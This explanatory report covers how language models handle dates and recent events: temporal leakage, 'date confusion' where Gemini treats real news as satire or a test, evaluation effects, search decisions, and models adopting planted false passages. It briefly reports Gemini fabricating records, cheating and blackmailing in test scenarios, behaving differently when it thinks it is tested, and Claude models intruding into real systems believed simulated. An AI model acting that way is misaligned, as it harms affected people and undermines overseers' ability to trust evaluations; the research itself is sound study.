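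Newer models still use later knowledge when asked to answer as of an earlier date. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, asked models about the outcome of an event as if it were 1, 14 or 30 days before the event. They also asked for encyclopedia-style texts as of an earlier date and measured the share of claims that drew on later facts. For example, a text about Twitter as of 2015 should not mention that Elon Musk bought the company.

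| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before | Later facts in encyclopedia texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% | 15.8% |

The figures for single events may overstate leakage, because the scoring formula counts any correct answer as a leak, and a well-informed person can often name the winner of an election the day before. Ding and colleagues attribute the high one-day rates to a weak sense of the exact boundary, but some of the answers may be forecasts. Forecasting would also explain why the rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 fall steeply as events get further from the boundary. It is a less likely explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which gives the true outcome about as often at 30 days as at one.

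The instruction's wording and position also matter. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" kept out more later knowledge than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both worked better when placed before the question than after it. The second wording resembles the date line in a system prompt. A tester who sets that line to 2009 gives the model a date but doesn't tell it to leave out later information.

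Training helped more than changing the prompt's wording. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge candidate answers against a cutoff and explain which facts came too late. They then trained two older Qwen models to produce such judgments. In the smaller one, the average leak rate on single events fell from 76.8 to 0.8 percent, while supervised fine-tuning on correct answers lowered it only to 35.5 percent. The encyclopedia texts are the better test, because a model can also avoid leaks on single events by declining to answer or answering incorrectly. In those texts, the share of facts from after the cutoff fell from 21.8 to 14.0 percent, roughly the level of GPT-5.4, and the claims became slightly more accurate.

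### When a model rejects the date

*Date confusion* is a model's refusal or failure to accept that the present is later than its training data suggests. A model with date confusion can have the evidence in its context and still reject it, unlike a chatbot that denies a news event because it did not search.

In the best-known case, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to Gemini 3 a day before its release on November 18, 2025, and told it that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model insisted that it was 2024, dismissed his attempts to prove otherwise and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. It had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, and it accepted the date and apologized once it could look things up. BusinessGhana's *Gemini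 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as claiming "a massive case of temporal shock". Other users posted similar encounters, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025).

Even with search, models sometimes treated later events as unreal. In February 2026, a user who often worked with Gemini 3 Pro published excerpts from its reasoning. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model found news from 2026 and described it as a sign of an alternate reality or satire. In another excerpt, it called newer language models fictional. In a third, it described the search results as a simulation and treated the date in its prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence that someone was testing it. The user added that the final answers were nearly always reasonable.

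These anecdotal reports show that date confusion happened but not how often, and people are more likely to post a strange conversation than an ordinary one.

The excerpts show a mistake that a model could avoid by simple reasoning. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than nine months after its declared cutoff, so every real conversation with the released model took place at least that long after the cutoff. A model that knew this would expect its search results to mention presidents, products and deaths it had not heard of, even if it could not guess the exact date.

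### Tracing date confusion to the training data

Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the cause in Gemini's training. In earlier work, described in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team had applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, with no reinforcement learning or other later training. The results on a range of safety tests were close to those of the released models, so SFT was the natural place to look. The team doesn't claim that this finding holds for other developers' models.

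For the follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), the Google DeepMind team wrote 800 prompts that ask a model to summarize a document dated 2026. A second model read each answer and the reasoning before it, and marked whether they expressed doubt that the year was really 2026. The score is the percentage of answers with such doubt.

The team then compared Gemini 3 Flash, which had the trait after its normal SFT, with Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, which did not. The comparison works by swapping parts of the training:

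1. Take 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo 3's SFT data.
2. Collect several sets of answers to them. One set consists of the answers in Olmo's own data, which the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the other sets.
3. Train a separate copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.
4. Test every copy on the 800 documents.

The copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers had date confusion, unlike the copy trained on Olmo's. Because both copies started from the same weights and saw the same prompts, the difference must come from the answers. Across the sets, a copy's score roughly followed that of the model that wrote its training answers, but was always lower. When the team mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share.

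To narrow this down, the team picked out the 734 prompts for which the Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned a date. It treated these prompts and the remaining 9,266 differently in four training runs.

| Answers to the 734 date-related prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | appears |
| removed | Olmo | almost unchanged by the removal |
| Olmo | Gemini | does not appear |
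| removed | Gemini | almost unchanged by the removal, so it remains |

The Gemini answers to about 7 percent of the prompts were therefore enough to cause the trait, and replacing them was enough to prevent it. Deleting them did almost nothing, so a developer who found these examples by searching the SFT data for date-related content and removed them would not have solved the problem.

The likely reason is that deletion leaves the model without instruction on how to handle a date, so it has to generalize from the rest of its training, and the other 9,266 answers from Gemini apparently also lead it to doubt dates. Replacing the answers gives it 734 examples of handling dates without doubting them. Google DeepMind could not tell what in the other answers has this effect. They may contain milder doubts that the search for dates missed. Or the model may infer from their general manner what sort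 of assistant it is supposed to be, and that sort of assistant doubts dates.

Deleting examples has worked for a similar problem. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines models whose training data contains so many examples of correcting false claims that they learn to contradict users who are right. Removing some of those examples made the models reject fewer true statements, as did adding examples of accepting true statements. In every case the models still rejected more than 90 percent of false claims. Deletion may have worked in this study because the unwanted habit came from a recognizable group of examples, while in Google DeepMind's experiment the remaining answers came from a model that had the trait itself. Adding or substituting good examples worked in both studies, so it is the safer choice for a developer who does not know which case applies.

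The experiment shows what can give Gemini 3 Flash the trait, but not exactly how the released model got it. The team used only Olmo's prompts, without trying the swap on Gemini's own, and did not investigate how Gemini 3.1 Pro came to doubt dates. The results suggest that a later training cutoff might not fix date confusion on its own, because a newer model could pick up the doubt from SFT answers written by an older one.

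Other developers' models may have the problem too. One reader of the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test on two of Google's open Gemma models and on Qwen3.5-27B. The Gemma models expressed disbelief about dates, but not much more than Qwen did.

### What date confusion does to safety tests

Developers test how a model behaves in invented situations, for example whether it will falsify records under pressure. These tests are informative only if the model would behave the same way in a real situation. Most researchers worry that a model might behave better than usual if it recognizes a test. The opposite concern is that a model will mistake a real situation for an invented one and act as though its actions have no consequences.

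The team at Google DeepMind studied what Gemini does when it notices that a situation is contrived. It used three sets of tests:

- In a collection of 40 office scenarios, the task conflicts with ethics. In one, Gemini has to make a clinic's patient records complete before an audit and discovers that some data is missing, so it can finish only by inventing the data.
- In a guessing game, Gemini has 15 tries to find a number between 1 and 1024, with feedback that is wrong 30 percent of the time. The answer is in a file that it can open, although the instructions forbid cheating.
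- In a blackmail scenario, Gemini plays an email assistant at a fictional company. An executive is about to delete it, and the emails reveal that he is having an affair.

A second model read Gemini's full reasoning and rated how clearly it treated the scenario as something other than what it was presented as. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in runs where its reasoning clearly did this as it did across all runs. Its behavior depended on what kind of situation it took the scenario to be. When its reasoning described a trap, it avoided unethical actions, and when it described a safety test, it took fewer of them than usual. When it described a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences, it took more. In one run, its reasoning described the scenario as a classic test of AI ethics and the task as a clever puzzle, and Gemini still manipulated the data.

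Noticing that a setting is artificial therefore does not reliably make a model behave better. Google DeepMind stresses that it found an association and did not show that the interpretation causes the behavior. It also cites evidence from Anthropic that Claude behaves better when it says it is being tested, so the effect may differ between model families.

Date confusion could lead a model to either interpretation. In the excerpts from February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro took real news for satire at one point and for part of a test at another. If it carried the first interpretation into a task with real tools, it might treat real records or money as props. Nobody has shown that this happens because of a date, and one result is evidence against a close connection. Google DeepMind's experiment with swapped answers also measured blackmail. Almost every swapped set of prompts changed the rate of blackmail,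 but only the date-related set changed date confusion by more than the set's size would predict. If doubting the date were a major cause of blackmail, the two should have risen and fallen together more closely.

A model that mistakes real systems for a simulation can do damage even when its training cutoff didn't cause the mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests, reportedly because the models thought the targets were part of a simulation. A wrong statement about internet access reportedly caused the mistake.

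Any date a tester puts in the prompt can affect the result. If the date is before the training cutoff, the model may draw on events that have supposedly not happened yet. A later date is more realistic, since people only use a model after its cutoff, but a model with date confusion may take it as a sign that the scenario is invented. The test is still representative if the model misreads real requests in the same way. But if the model accepts the date from a real user and doubts it in a staged scenario with other odd details, the test could make its behavior look better or worse than it is in use.

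Developers test a model around its release, but people keep using it as its knowledge ages and search results contain more and more that it has never encountered. Date confusion may therefore become more common than it was in those tests, but none of these studies measured whether it does.

A developer could measure it before release by running the same scenarios with dates one month, one year and two years after the cutoff, with documents to match each date, and comparing the model's doubts and behavior. Most testing software would need a small change first, because none of the eleven widely used evaluation programs and leaderboards that Zahran and colleagues examined fixed the date by default. The comparison would also need many runs per date, because even ordinary exam scores changed by about two percentage points from one plausible date to another.

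## When does a model look things up, and can it judge what it finds?

A model with a search tool can answer questions about events after its training cutoff, but only if a search takes place, the search finds the right pages, and the model reads them correctly.

### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks who the mayor of a town is. Retrieval then has five steps:

1. **Query.** The model, or software in front of it, turns the question into search terms. It may have to add details that the user left out, such as the name of the town.
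2. **Search.** A search engine compares the query with its index, a stored record of the pages it has visited. In the first hours after an event, the index may lack the pages that report it.
3. **Ranking.** The engine sorts the matches by how relevant they seem. An old page that contains exactly the right words can come out ahead of a new one.
4. **Insertion.** Software copies the top pages, or passages from them, into the context.
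5. **Answer.** The model predicts an answer from the question and the passages together.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues named this method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), and people in the field still call it RAG. In one version of their system, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the top-ranked documents z. p(z | x) is the weight the ranking gives each document. The product is the probability that the language model generates the answer, token by token, given that document.

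The invented town from the section on effective cutoffs shows how the formula works. Mayor Lind has replaced Mayor Osei, and the search finds three versions of the town's page.

| Page (invented numbers) | Weight from the ranking | Probability of "Lind" after reading it | Probability of "Osei" after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2021 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 2019 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

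"Lind" gets a probability of 0.54 + 0.03 + 0.005, or about 0.58, and "Osei" gets about 0.30. If the ranking had given the 2021 page a weight of 0.7 and the 2023 page 0.2, "Osei" would have had a probability of 0.62 and "Lind" 0.26. The language model and the pages are the same in both cases, so a bad ranking alone can produce an outdated answer.

The 2020 system ran a search for every question. In today's chatbots, the model usually decides whether to search. The software lists the available tools in the context, and the model can write a request to one of them instead of an answer. The software then runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model answers or searches again. All the pages are in the context together, and how much each one counts depends on how the model responds to the whole text, no longer on a formula that weights them.

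Some products also have a router, a separate program that sends each question to a particular model or tool. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University says in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) that companies do not search for every question because searching uses computing power and makes users wait, and that they do not disclose how their routers work.

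The trade-off itself is simple. A search is worth running if

p × (cost of a wrong answer) > cost of the search

where p is the probability that the answer from the weights is wrong and a search would correct it. If a wrong answer costs a hundred times as much as a search, searching pays whenever p is above 1 percent. The trouble is in estimating p. A model has to judge whether the world has changed since its cutoff, using weights that contain nothing from after the cutoff.

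### What published instructions say about searching

Developers try to help with instructions in the system prompt, the most basic of which gives the current date. When Claude Opus 4 came out, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that almost every provider's prompt includes it.

Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page from the French edition of its documentation, prints the full English system prompt of July 24, 2026. The prompt has a slot for the current date and gives the end of May 2026 as the reliable knowledge cutoff. Under the prompt, Claude should answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date. For current events, such as who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, say that this may be out of date, and recommend a web search. If a user mentions something that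 supposedly happened after May 2026 and Claude can't check it, Claude should neither confirm nor deny it.

The same prompt includes one piece of later news. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. The prompt gives the dates and states that Claude knows of these events only from this notice. It also tells Claude not to deny that the suspension happened, evidently because Anthropic expected that it otherwise might.

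According to Willison, Claude would deny that Donald Trump was president because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, so an earlier prompt included language to address this. Anthropic dropped that language for Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026.

None of this shows when Claude searches. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the company publishes only a version used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use other versions, and developers who use the API don't get these prompts. Willison adds that Anthropic leaves out the tool descriptions, where one would expect to find guidance on using the tools. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, an unofficial capture from April 2026 published by elvec1o, lists a new section called "search_first" at the top of the behavior instructions. An anonymous capture is weak evidence,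 but such a section would make sense in a version for chats with search.

One published rule on when to search is in the October 30, 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7*. If someone asks for the dose of an over-the-counter medicine for a child, Claude should search for the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it should give no number from memory and refer the person to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. Because the subject triggers the search, the model doesn't have to notice that its knowledge might be old, which makes the rule suitable for questions that don't look time-sensitive.

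### The capture of Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, a WIRED reporter asked the free, default versions of four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. WIRED published the results in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. The cutoffs in the table are those reported in the article.

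| Chatbot | Cutoff | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | January 2025 | Confirmed the attack, gave background and cited 15 sources |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 (reliable knowledge) | Said that this had not happened as of its cutoff, then searched and summarized the news from 10 sources |
| ChatGPT 5.1 | September 30, 2024 | Denied that the attack or the capture had happened |
| Perplexity | model unknown | Denied it and said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" |

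ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media had confused the user. Perplexity's AI search engine also blamed misinformation. A Perplexity spokesperson later told WIRED that the company's system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a weaker model.

No cutoff in the table is close to January 2026, so the cutoff can't explain why two chatbots got the answer right and two got it wrong. Gemini and Claude found the news, so it was already available through search. Perplexity's phrase "as of late 2025" suggests that its model may have retrieved web pages, but none from that morning. If so, a search ran, and the fault lay in the query or the ranking.

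When the Tow Center repeated the question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blame inconsistent decisions about when to search. Some readers commenting on Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reported getting a correct answer from ChatGPT even earlier, on the afternoon of January 3.

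Two runs can't show how often ChatGPT made the wrong decision, or why its decision changed. By January 5 there was far more coverage to find, and OpenAI could have adjusted its routing after the embarrassment. The model may also have been close to the boundary between searching and not searching, where ordinary randomness could change the decision. Republic World (2026) also tested several chatbots around January 5 and found most accurate, but judged ChatGPT's answer ambiguous. Republic World worded its question differently, which may have affected the answer.

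WIRED calls the failure "expected behavior" because a model can't know about events after its cutoff, but CJR calls it a product defect because the companies advertise search as the solution to this limitation. OpenAI, for instance, says in its marketing that ChatGPT will choose to search based on what the user asks.

The Tow Center has the better argument. The cutoff explains why the fact was missing from the weights, but WIRED itself attributes Claude's correct answer to its search tool, and ChatGPT had one too. ChatGPT was also wrong to deny the invasion, because its cutoff was 15 months old and a question that presupposes an invasion is some evidence that one has happened. Even without searching, a model that had only been told to neither confirm nor deny events after its cutoff would have given a much less harmful answer.

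How many people such an answer misleads depends partly on how many get news from chatbots. WIRED cites a Pew Research Center survey from October 2025 in which 9 percent of Americans said they sometimes or often do, and 75 percent said they never do.

### How a model misses a gap in its own knowledge

Models that can search the web can still give outdated answers, as a small test from September 2026 illustrates. For the Tom's Guide article *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, a journalist asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five questions with search available. ChatGPT got all five right. Claude correctly named the winner of the 2026 World Cup and the new Siri feature in iOS 27, Apple's latest phone software. But it gave the iPhone 17 as the newest iPhone, did not recognize Claude Fable 5.1 as the newest flagship Claude model, and missed a recent change to Google Home. Gemini also got the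 question about Claude wrong.

The two questions Claude answered correctly contained "2026" or "iOS 27". A model whose training data never mentioned iOS 27 has no ready answer, which is a good reason to search. For "What is the newest iPhone?", though, the weights already contain an answer that was once correct. Five questions are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show how a model could search when a topic is missing from its training data and still miss changes to topics it was trained on.

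Claude's answer about its own product line was wrong for another reason. The journalist was using Claude 4.6, which is older than Claude Opus 5, yet Claude named Opus 5 as the newest flagship, so the name must have come from the context. The answer also closely resembles the product description in Anthropic's system prompts, which describes Claude Mythos Preview as available only to a small number of trusted organizations. Claude seems to have applied this restriction to newer models as well. A system prompt can make up for outdated weights, but the model can misread it.

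To decide well when to search, a model needs some way to tell whether it has learned the answer. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so they could check which text the model was trained on. They wrote multiple-choice questions from that text and collected other questions about events after March 25, 2025, which they give as OLMo 2's release cutoff. The model answered each question and then judged whether its answer was right.

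The abstract reports that these judgments were reliable on learned material, at 83 percent, but fell to chance on new material, at 49 percent. The table shows results for the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, when it did not write out its reasoning first. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows the score the model would have got by calling every answer "right" or every answer "wrong", whichever scores higher.

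| Questions | Answers that were right | Judgments that were right | Best score from one fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, academic texts | 83.0% | 83.8% | 83.0% ("right") |
| Learned, web texts | 80.2% | 79.7% | 80.2% ("right") |
| New, news quiz | 43.6% | 54.8% | 56.4% ("wrong") |
| New, current events | 43.8% | 53.5% | 56.2% ("wrong") |

Seen this way, the model's judgment was hardly informative even on learned material, so it did not collapse on new material. The model could have scored about 83 percent on learned material by always trusting its own answers. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the balance between right and wrong answers. On the new questions, the model must have called some of its answers wrong, since trusting all of them would have scored only 44 percent. But it did no better than if it had called every answer wrong. Writing out its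 reasoning first did not help, with scores of 49.0 and 49.9 percent on the new questions.

The new questions were also unusually hard. Ye and colleagues removed every question that any of the three model sizes answered correctly even once in 11 open-ended attempts. They did this to exclude facts that the models might already have known, but it makes the models look worse on new events in general than they are. OLMo 2 also had to choose an option. Some models do decline to answer questions about recent events, as Claude Sonnet 4 frequently did in LLMLagBench.

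Consistency across repeated answers is a more promising signal. When Ye and colleagues repeated the questions, the largest model's most common choice accounted for 90 to 95 percent of its answers on learned material and about 79 percent on new material. A developer could have the model search when its answers vary, though this would require running the model several times before each decision. This method would still miss an outdated fact that the model has learned well, such as which iPhone is the newest.

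### When a page contradicts the weights

A search can create a *knowledge conflict*, a disagreement between the model's parametric knowledge and text in the context. The model should trust the page if its own knowledge is outdated, but rely on that knowledge if the page is false.

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou tested whether a false document could override a model's correct answer and whether a true document could correct a wrong one. They also related the outcome to how far the document's claim had been altered and how confident the model was in its own answer. False documents did override correct answers. But for events after its cutoff, a model usually has no answer of its own to check a document against.

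*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested that situation directly with 3,629 questions about dated news events, split into two groups. The first group has 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the cutoffs of the five models tested on it. The second has 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study. The sixth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was not available for the first group.

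For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length in the style of a news report. One supported the true answer, one supported a plausible false answer, and one contained no answer. Each model first answered without a passage, which showed what it knew on its own, and then with each passage in turn. The *Baseline* prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, warned that the passage might be wrong, and told it to give the answer it believed correct if the two disagreed.

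Gemini 3 Flash also sorted the answers into four groups: the true answer, the planted false answer, a refusal, and any other error. The table shows the results with the Baseline prompt for events after the cutoff.

| Model | Right with no passage | Right with a true passage | Planted answer with a false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.3% | 82.7% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.8% | 82.0% | 88.8% |
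| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.8% | 86.6% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.6% | 86.9% | 92.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.0% | 86.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% | 71.6% | 71.6% |

Four of the six models gave the planted answer from a false passage more often than they gave the true answer from a true passage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more cautious, but equally so with true and false passages. Only o4-mini did better with true passages, by about six points. The false passages may have stated their answers more plainly, which would explain why some models did worse with true ones. But there is no evidence in these figures that the models could generally tell true passages from false ones.

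When the passage did not contain the answer, GPT-4.1 Mini declined to answer only 27.0 percent of the time. It could answer fewer than 5 percent of these questions unaided, so most of the answers it gave must have been wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 80.9 percent of the time.

Knowledge of events before the cutoff made some models less likely to adopt planted answers about them. GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7 percent of the planted answers for those events and 92.0 percent for events after the cutoff. For o4-mini, the rates were 33.9 and 80.5 percent. The other three models tested on both groups adopted about 80 percent for events before the cutoff, and their rates were 8 to 14 points higher for events after it.

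The two groups of questions differ in topic and difficulty, so the cutoff may not account for the whole increase. On questions from before its cutoff, GPT-5.1 adopted 33.1 percent of the planted answers when it had answered correctly with no passage, and 76.4 percent when it had not. If it had known none of the earlier answers, its overall rate would presumably have been about 76 percent instead of 43. Not knowing the answers would therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the rise to 92 percent. The rest could come from partial knowledge, such as remembering who was a plausible candidate for a post, or from differences between the two groups of questions.

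### Why telling a model to verify can backfire

An obvious remedy is to have the model check the passage first. In their *Verify* prompt, Lai and Huang tell the model to decline to answer unless the passage is trustworthy, relevant, consistent and sufficient. They also tell it to base its answer mainly on the passage, although it may use its own knowledge to spot obvious contradictions.

| Model | Planted answers before the cutoff, Baseline | Planted answers before the cutoff, Verify | Change after the cutoff, in points |
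|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | −4.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | −12.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | −0.7 |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | +13.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | | −10.7 |

On questions about events before the cutoff, Verify made all five models adopt more falsehoods. One question asked whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US Department of Health and Human Services. With no passage, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra. When given a passage that named Julian Castro, it still answered Becerra under Baseline but switched to Castro under Verify.

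A fluent false report passes most of the checks in the prompt because it is relevant, consistent and detailed enough to answer the question, and the model has no second source to compare it with. Once the report passes, the prompt requires the model to put it ahead of what the model already knows. In 92.2 percent of the cases where GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer under Verify but not under Baseline, its Baseline answer had been correct.

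Verify also made models reject good evidence. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages about events before the cutoff fell from 92.3 to 62.5 percent, almost entirely because it declined to answer. A model could make both errors on the same question. Asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini declined to answer when the passage correctly named the America First Caucus, but accepted a passage that called it the Freedom First Caucus.

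After the cutoff, Verify led three models to adopt fewer falsehoods, but mostly by making them answer less often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving the planted answer on 247 questions, of which it declined to answer 243 and got four right. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6 to 56.0 percent.

Lai and Huang compared four prompts to see which part of the prompt led models to adopt planted answers. They used the 902 most recent questions, about events from December 2025 to April 2026. *Passage-first* gives the passage priority without asking the model to check it. *Soft* asks the model to weigh the passage against its own knowledge and to prefer its knowledge if the passage seems wrong. The table gives the share of planted answers adopted under each prompt.

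| Prompt | o4-mini | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.3% | 93.6% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 95.1% |
| Passage-first | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Verify | 95.6% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 79.2% | 92.2% |
| Soft | 69.0% | 92.7% | 94.5% | 92.0% | 94.6% |

Giving the passage priority raised adoption in every model, and Verify, which asks for a check, lowered it again by 1.8 to 17.5 points. The priority rule therefore seems to cause the harm, and the check seems to help somewhat. For o4-mini, the rule added 15.1 points and the check removed only 1.8. The prompts also differ in wording, so the comparison does not fully separate the two effects.

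A follow-up with o4-mini suggests that users would be unlikely to notice the switch. Lai and Huang picked 31 questions on which Verify had replaced a correct answer, and asked the model to state what it knew, compare this with the passage and then answer. It still gave the false answer on 27 of them. Its responses did not mention its earlier answer or point out a conflict, and some of the longer ones argued for the false answer.

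### A remedy that relies on memory

If the harm comes from prioritizing the passage, telling the model to prioritize its own knowledge might undo it. Lai and Huang's *Adversarial-Aware* prompt warns the model that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells it to trust its own knowledge if the two disagree.

The new prompt worked very well before the cutoff. Depending on the model, it restored 82.5 to 98.9 percent of the correct answers that Verify had replaced with planted ones. Accuracy with true passages differed from Baseline by less than one point.

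On post-cutoff questions, Lai and Huang tested the prompt only on o4-mini. It adopted 75.2 percent of the planted answers, compared with 82.3 percent under Baseline, and its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points. The improvement is small because the prompt has so little existing knowledge to protect. With no passage, o4-mini answered only 10.0 percent of these questions correctly, the best result of the six models. Some of those answers were about older facts. For example, Microsoft had announced the end of support for Windows 10 long before it took effect in October 2025, so the date could have been in a model's training data.

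A warning can still help when the model doesn't know the answer. On questions about events before the cutoff that GPT-5.1 could not answer alone, the Adversarial-Aware prompt lowered adoption from 76.4 to 54.1 percent, so it apparently made the model more suspicious in general. The Soft prompt lowered o4-mini's adoption to 69.0 percent on questions about events after the cutoff. But nobody tested Soft with true passages, so the model may have become equally reluctant to accept real news.

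That would be a serious drawback, because a model that always trusts its own knowledge over a contradicting page will give outdated answers. If it learned in training that Osei is mayor and a new page correctly names Lind, it will still answer Osei. The remedy would then encourage the model to disbelieve correct news, as date confusion does. FutureBench does not report separately on facts that changed after the cutoff, where this risk would be greatest.

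A model can compare several independent sources without relying on what it remembers, but FutureBench could not test this because each model saw a single passage with no publisher, date or link, and could not search for another. The adoption rates also apply only to false passages, and most search results are presumably accurate. All six models are from 2025 or earlier, with cutoffs between June and October 2024, and current models may handle such conflicts better. A language model wrote the passages and graded the answers. No human checked the grades, although a second model agreed with 92 percent of them in a balanced sample.

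### False claims in live use

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, has tested chatbots on claims that were circulating. Since February 2026, its reporters have written a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check, put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models, and asked it again after publication. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Because this is a count rather than a rate, it can't be compared with FutureBench's percentages.

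Many of the errors had little to do with a training cutoff. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real. A model trained on the latest news could have made the same mistake, because the difficulty was recognizing a fake image. Other errors concerned events that were years old. Grok misidentified a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as one in Tel Aviv, and Gemini 3.1 Pro mislabeled footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

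Outdated knowledge is a more likely explanation for one of Grok's errors. Grok was asked whether the British prime minister had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. It correctly said no but attributed a false statement to Mamdani. After Full Fact published its article, Grok stopped making that error but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. He took office in January 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's declared cutoff. Grok had apparently used new information on one point and old information on another in the same answer.

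Another case resembles FutureBench's false passages. A Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London over the city's priorities. It then claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, citing the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks. The search had returned pages on the subject, and the model treated them as reliable.

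Correct pages also changed models' answers. After Full Fact published its articles, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly, as did every model that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. But the fact checks did not help two Gemini models, which continued to give incorrect information about an AI-generated image of Earth that was supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission.

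OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact had tested the models through their programming interfaces, which OpenAI said do not give the typical ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves, which matters a great deal for the errors about pictures. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them.

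Google's retest is weak evidence because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company about the errors. By then, Gemini could presumably find the fact checks online, but they had not been published when the original questions were asked. Full Fact is now developing a benchmark for chatbots. If the benchmark recorded whether each model searched and which pages it read, it could distinguish errors caused by not searching from errors caused by relying on a bad result.

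## What harm does outdated knowledge do when nobody asks about the news?

Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter (µg/dL) in factory workers calls for action. The model answered from US workplace standards, which set higher, less protective thresholds. Its answer left out the European Union's biological limit of 15 µg/dL, adopted in February 2024, and included no warning that the information might be out of date. In their benchmark, Llama 3.1's knowledge seems to end around October 2023, about four months before the EU rule.

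This is a single conversation, and how bad the answer was depends on where the workers are. An EU limit doesn't replace American standards for an American factory, but a European safety officer could easily have asked the same question and received the same answer.

The question contains no date and no word like "latest", so it looks as timeless as a question about the boiling point of lead. The user has no reason to suspect that the rule is new. The model may not search, because it can already produce an answer.

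### Why older statements can win

The EU rule came after the model's effective cutoff, but a model can also miss a change that is in its training data. Suppose that n_old texts give an old limit, n_new texts give a new one, and nothing else in the wording tells them apart. If the model gives the new limit a probability of p and the old one 1 − p, its training error on these texts is

error = −n_old ln(1 − p) − n_new ln p

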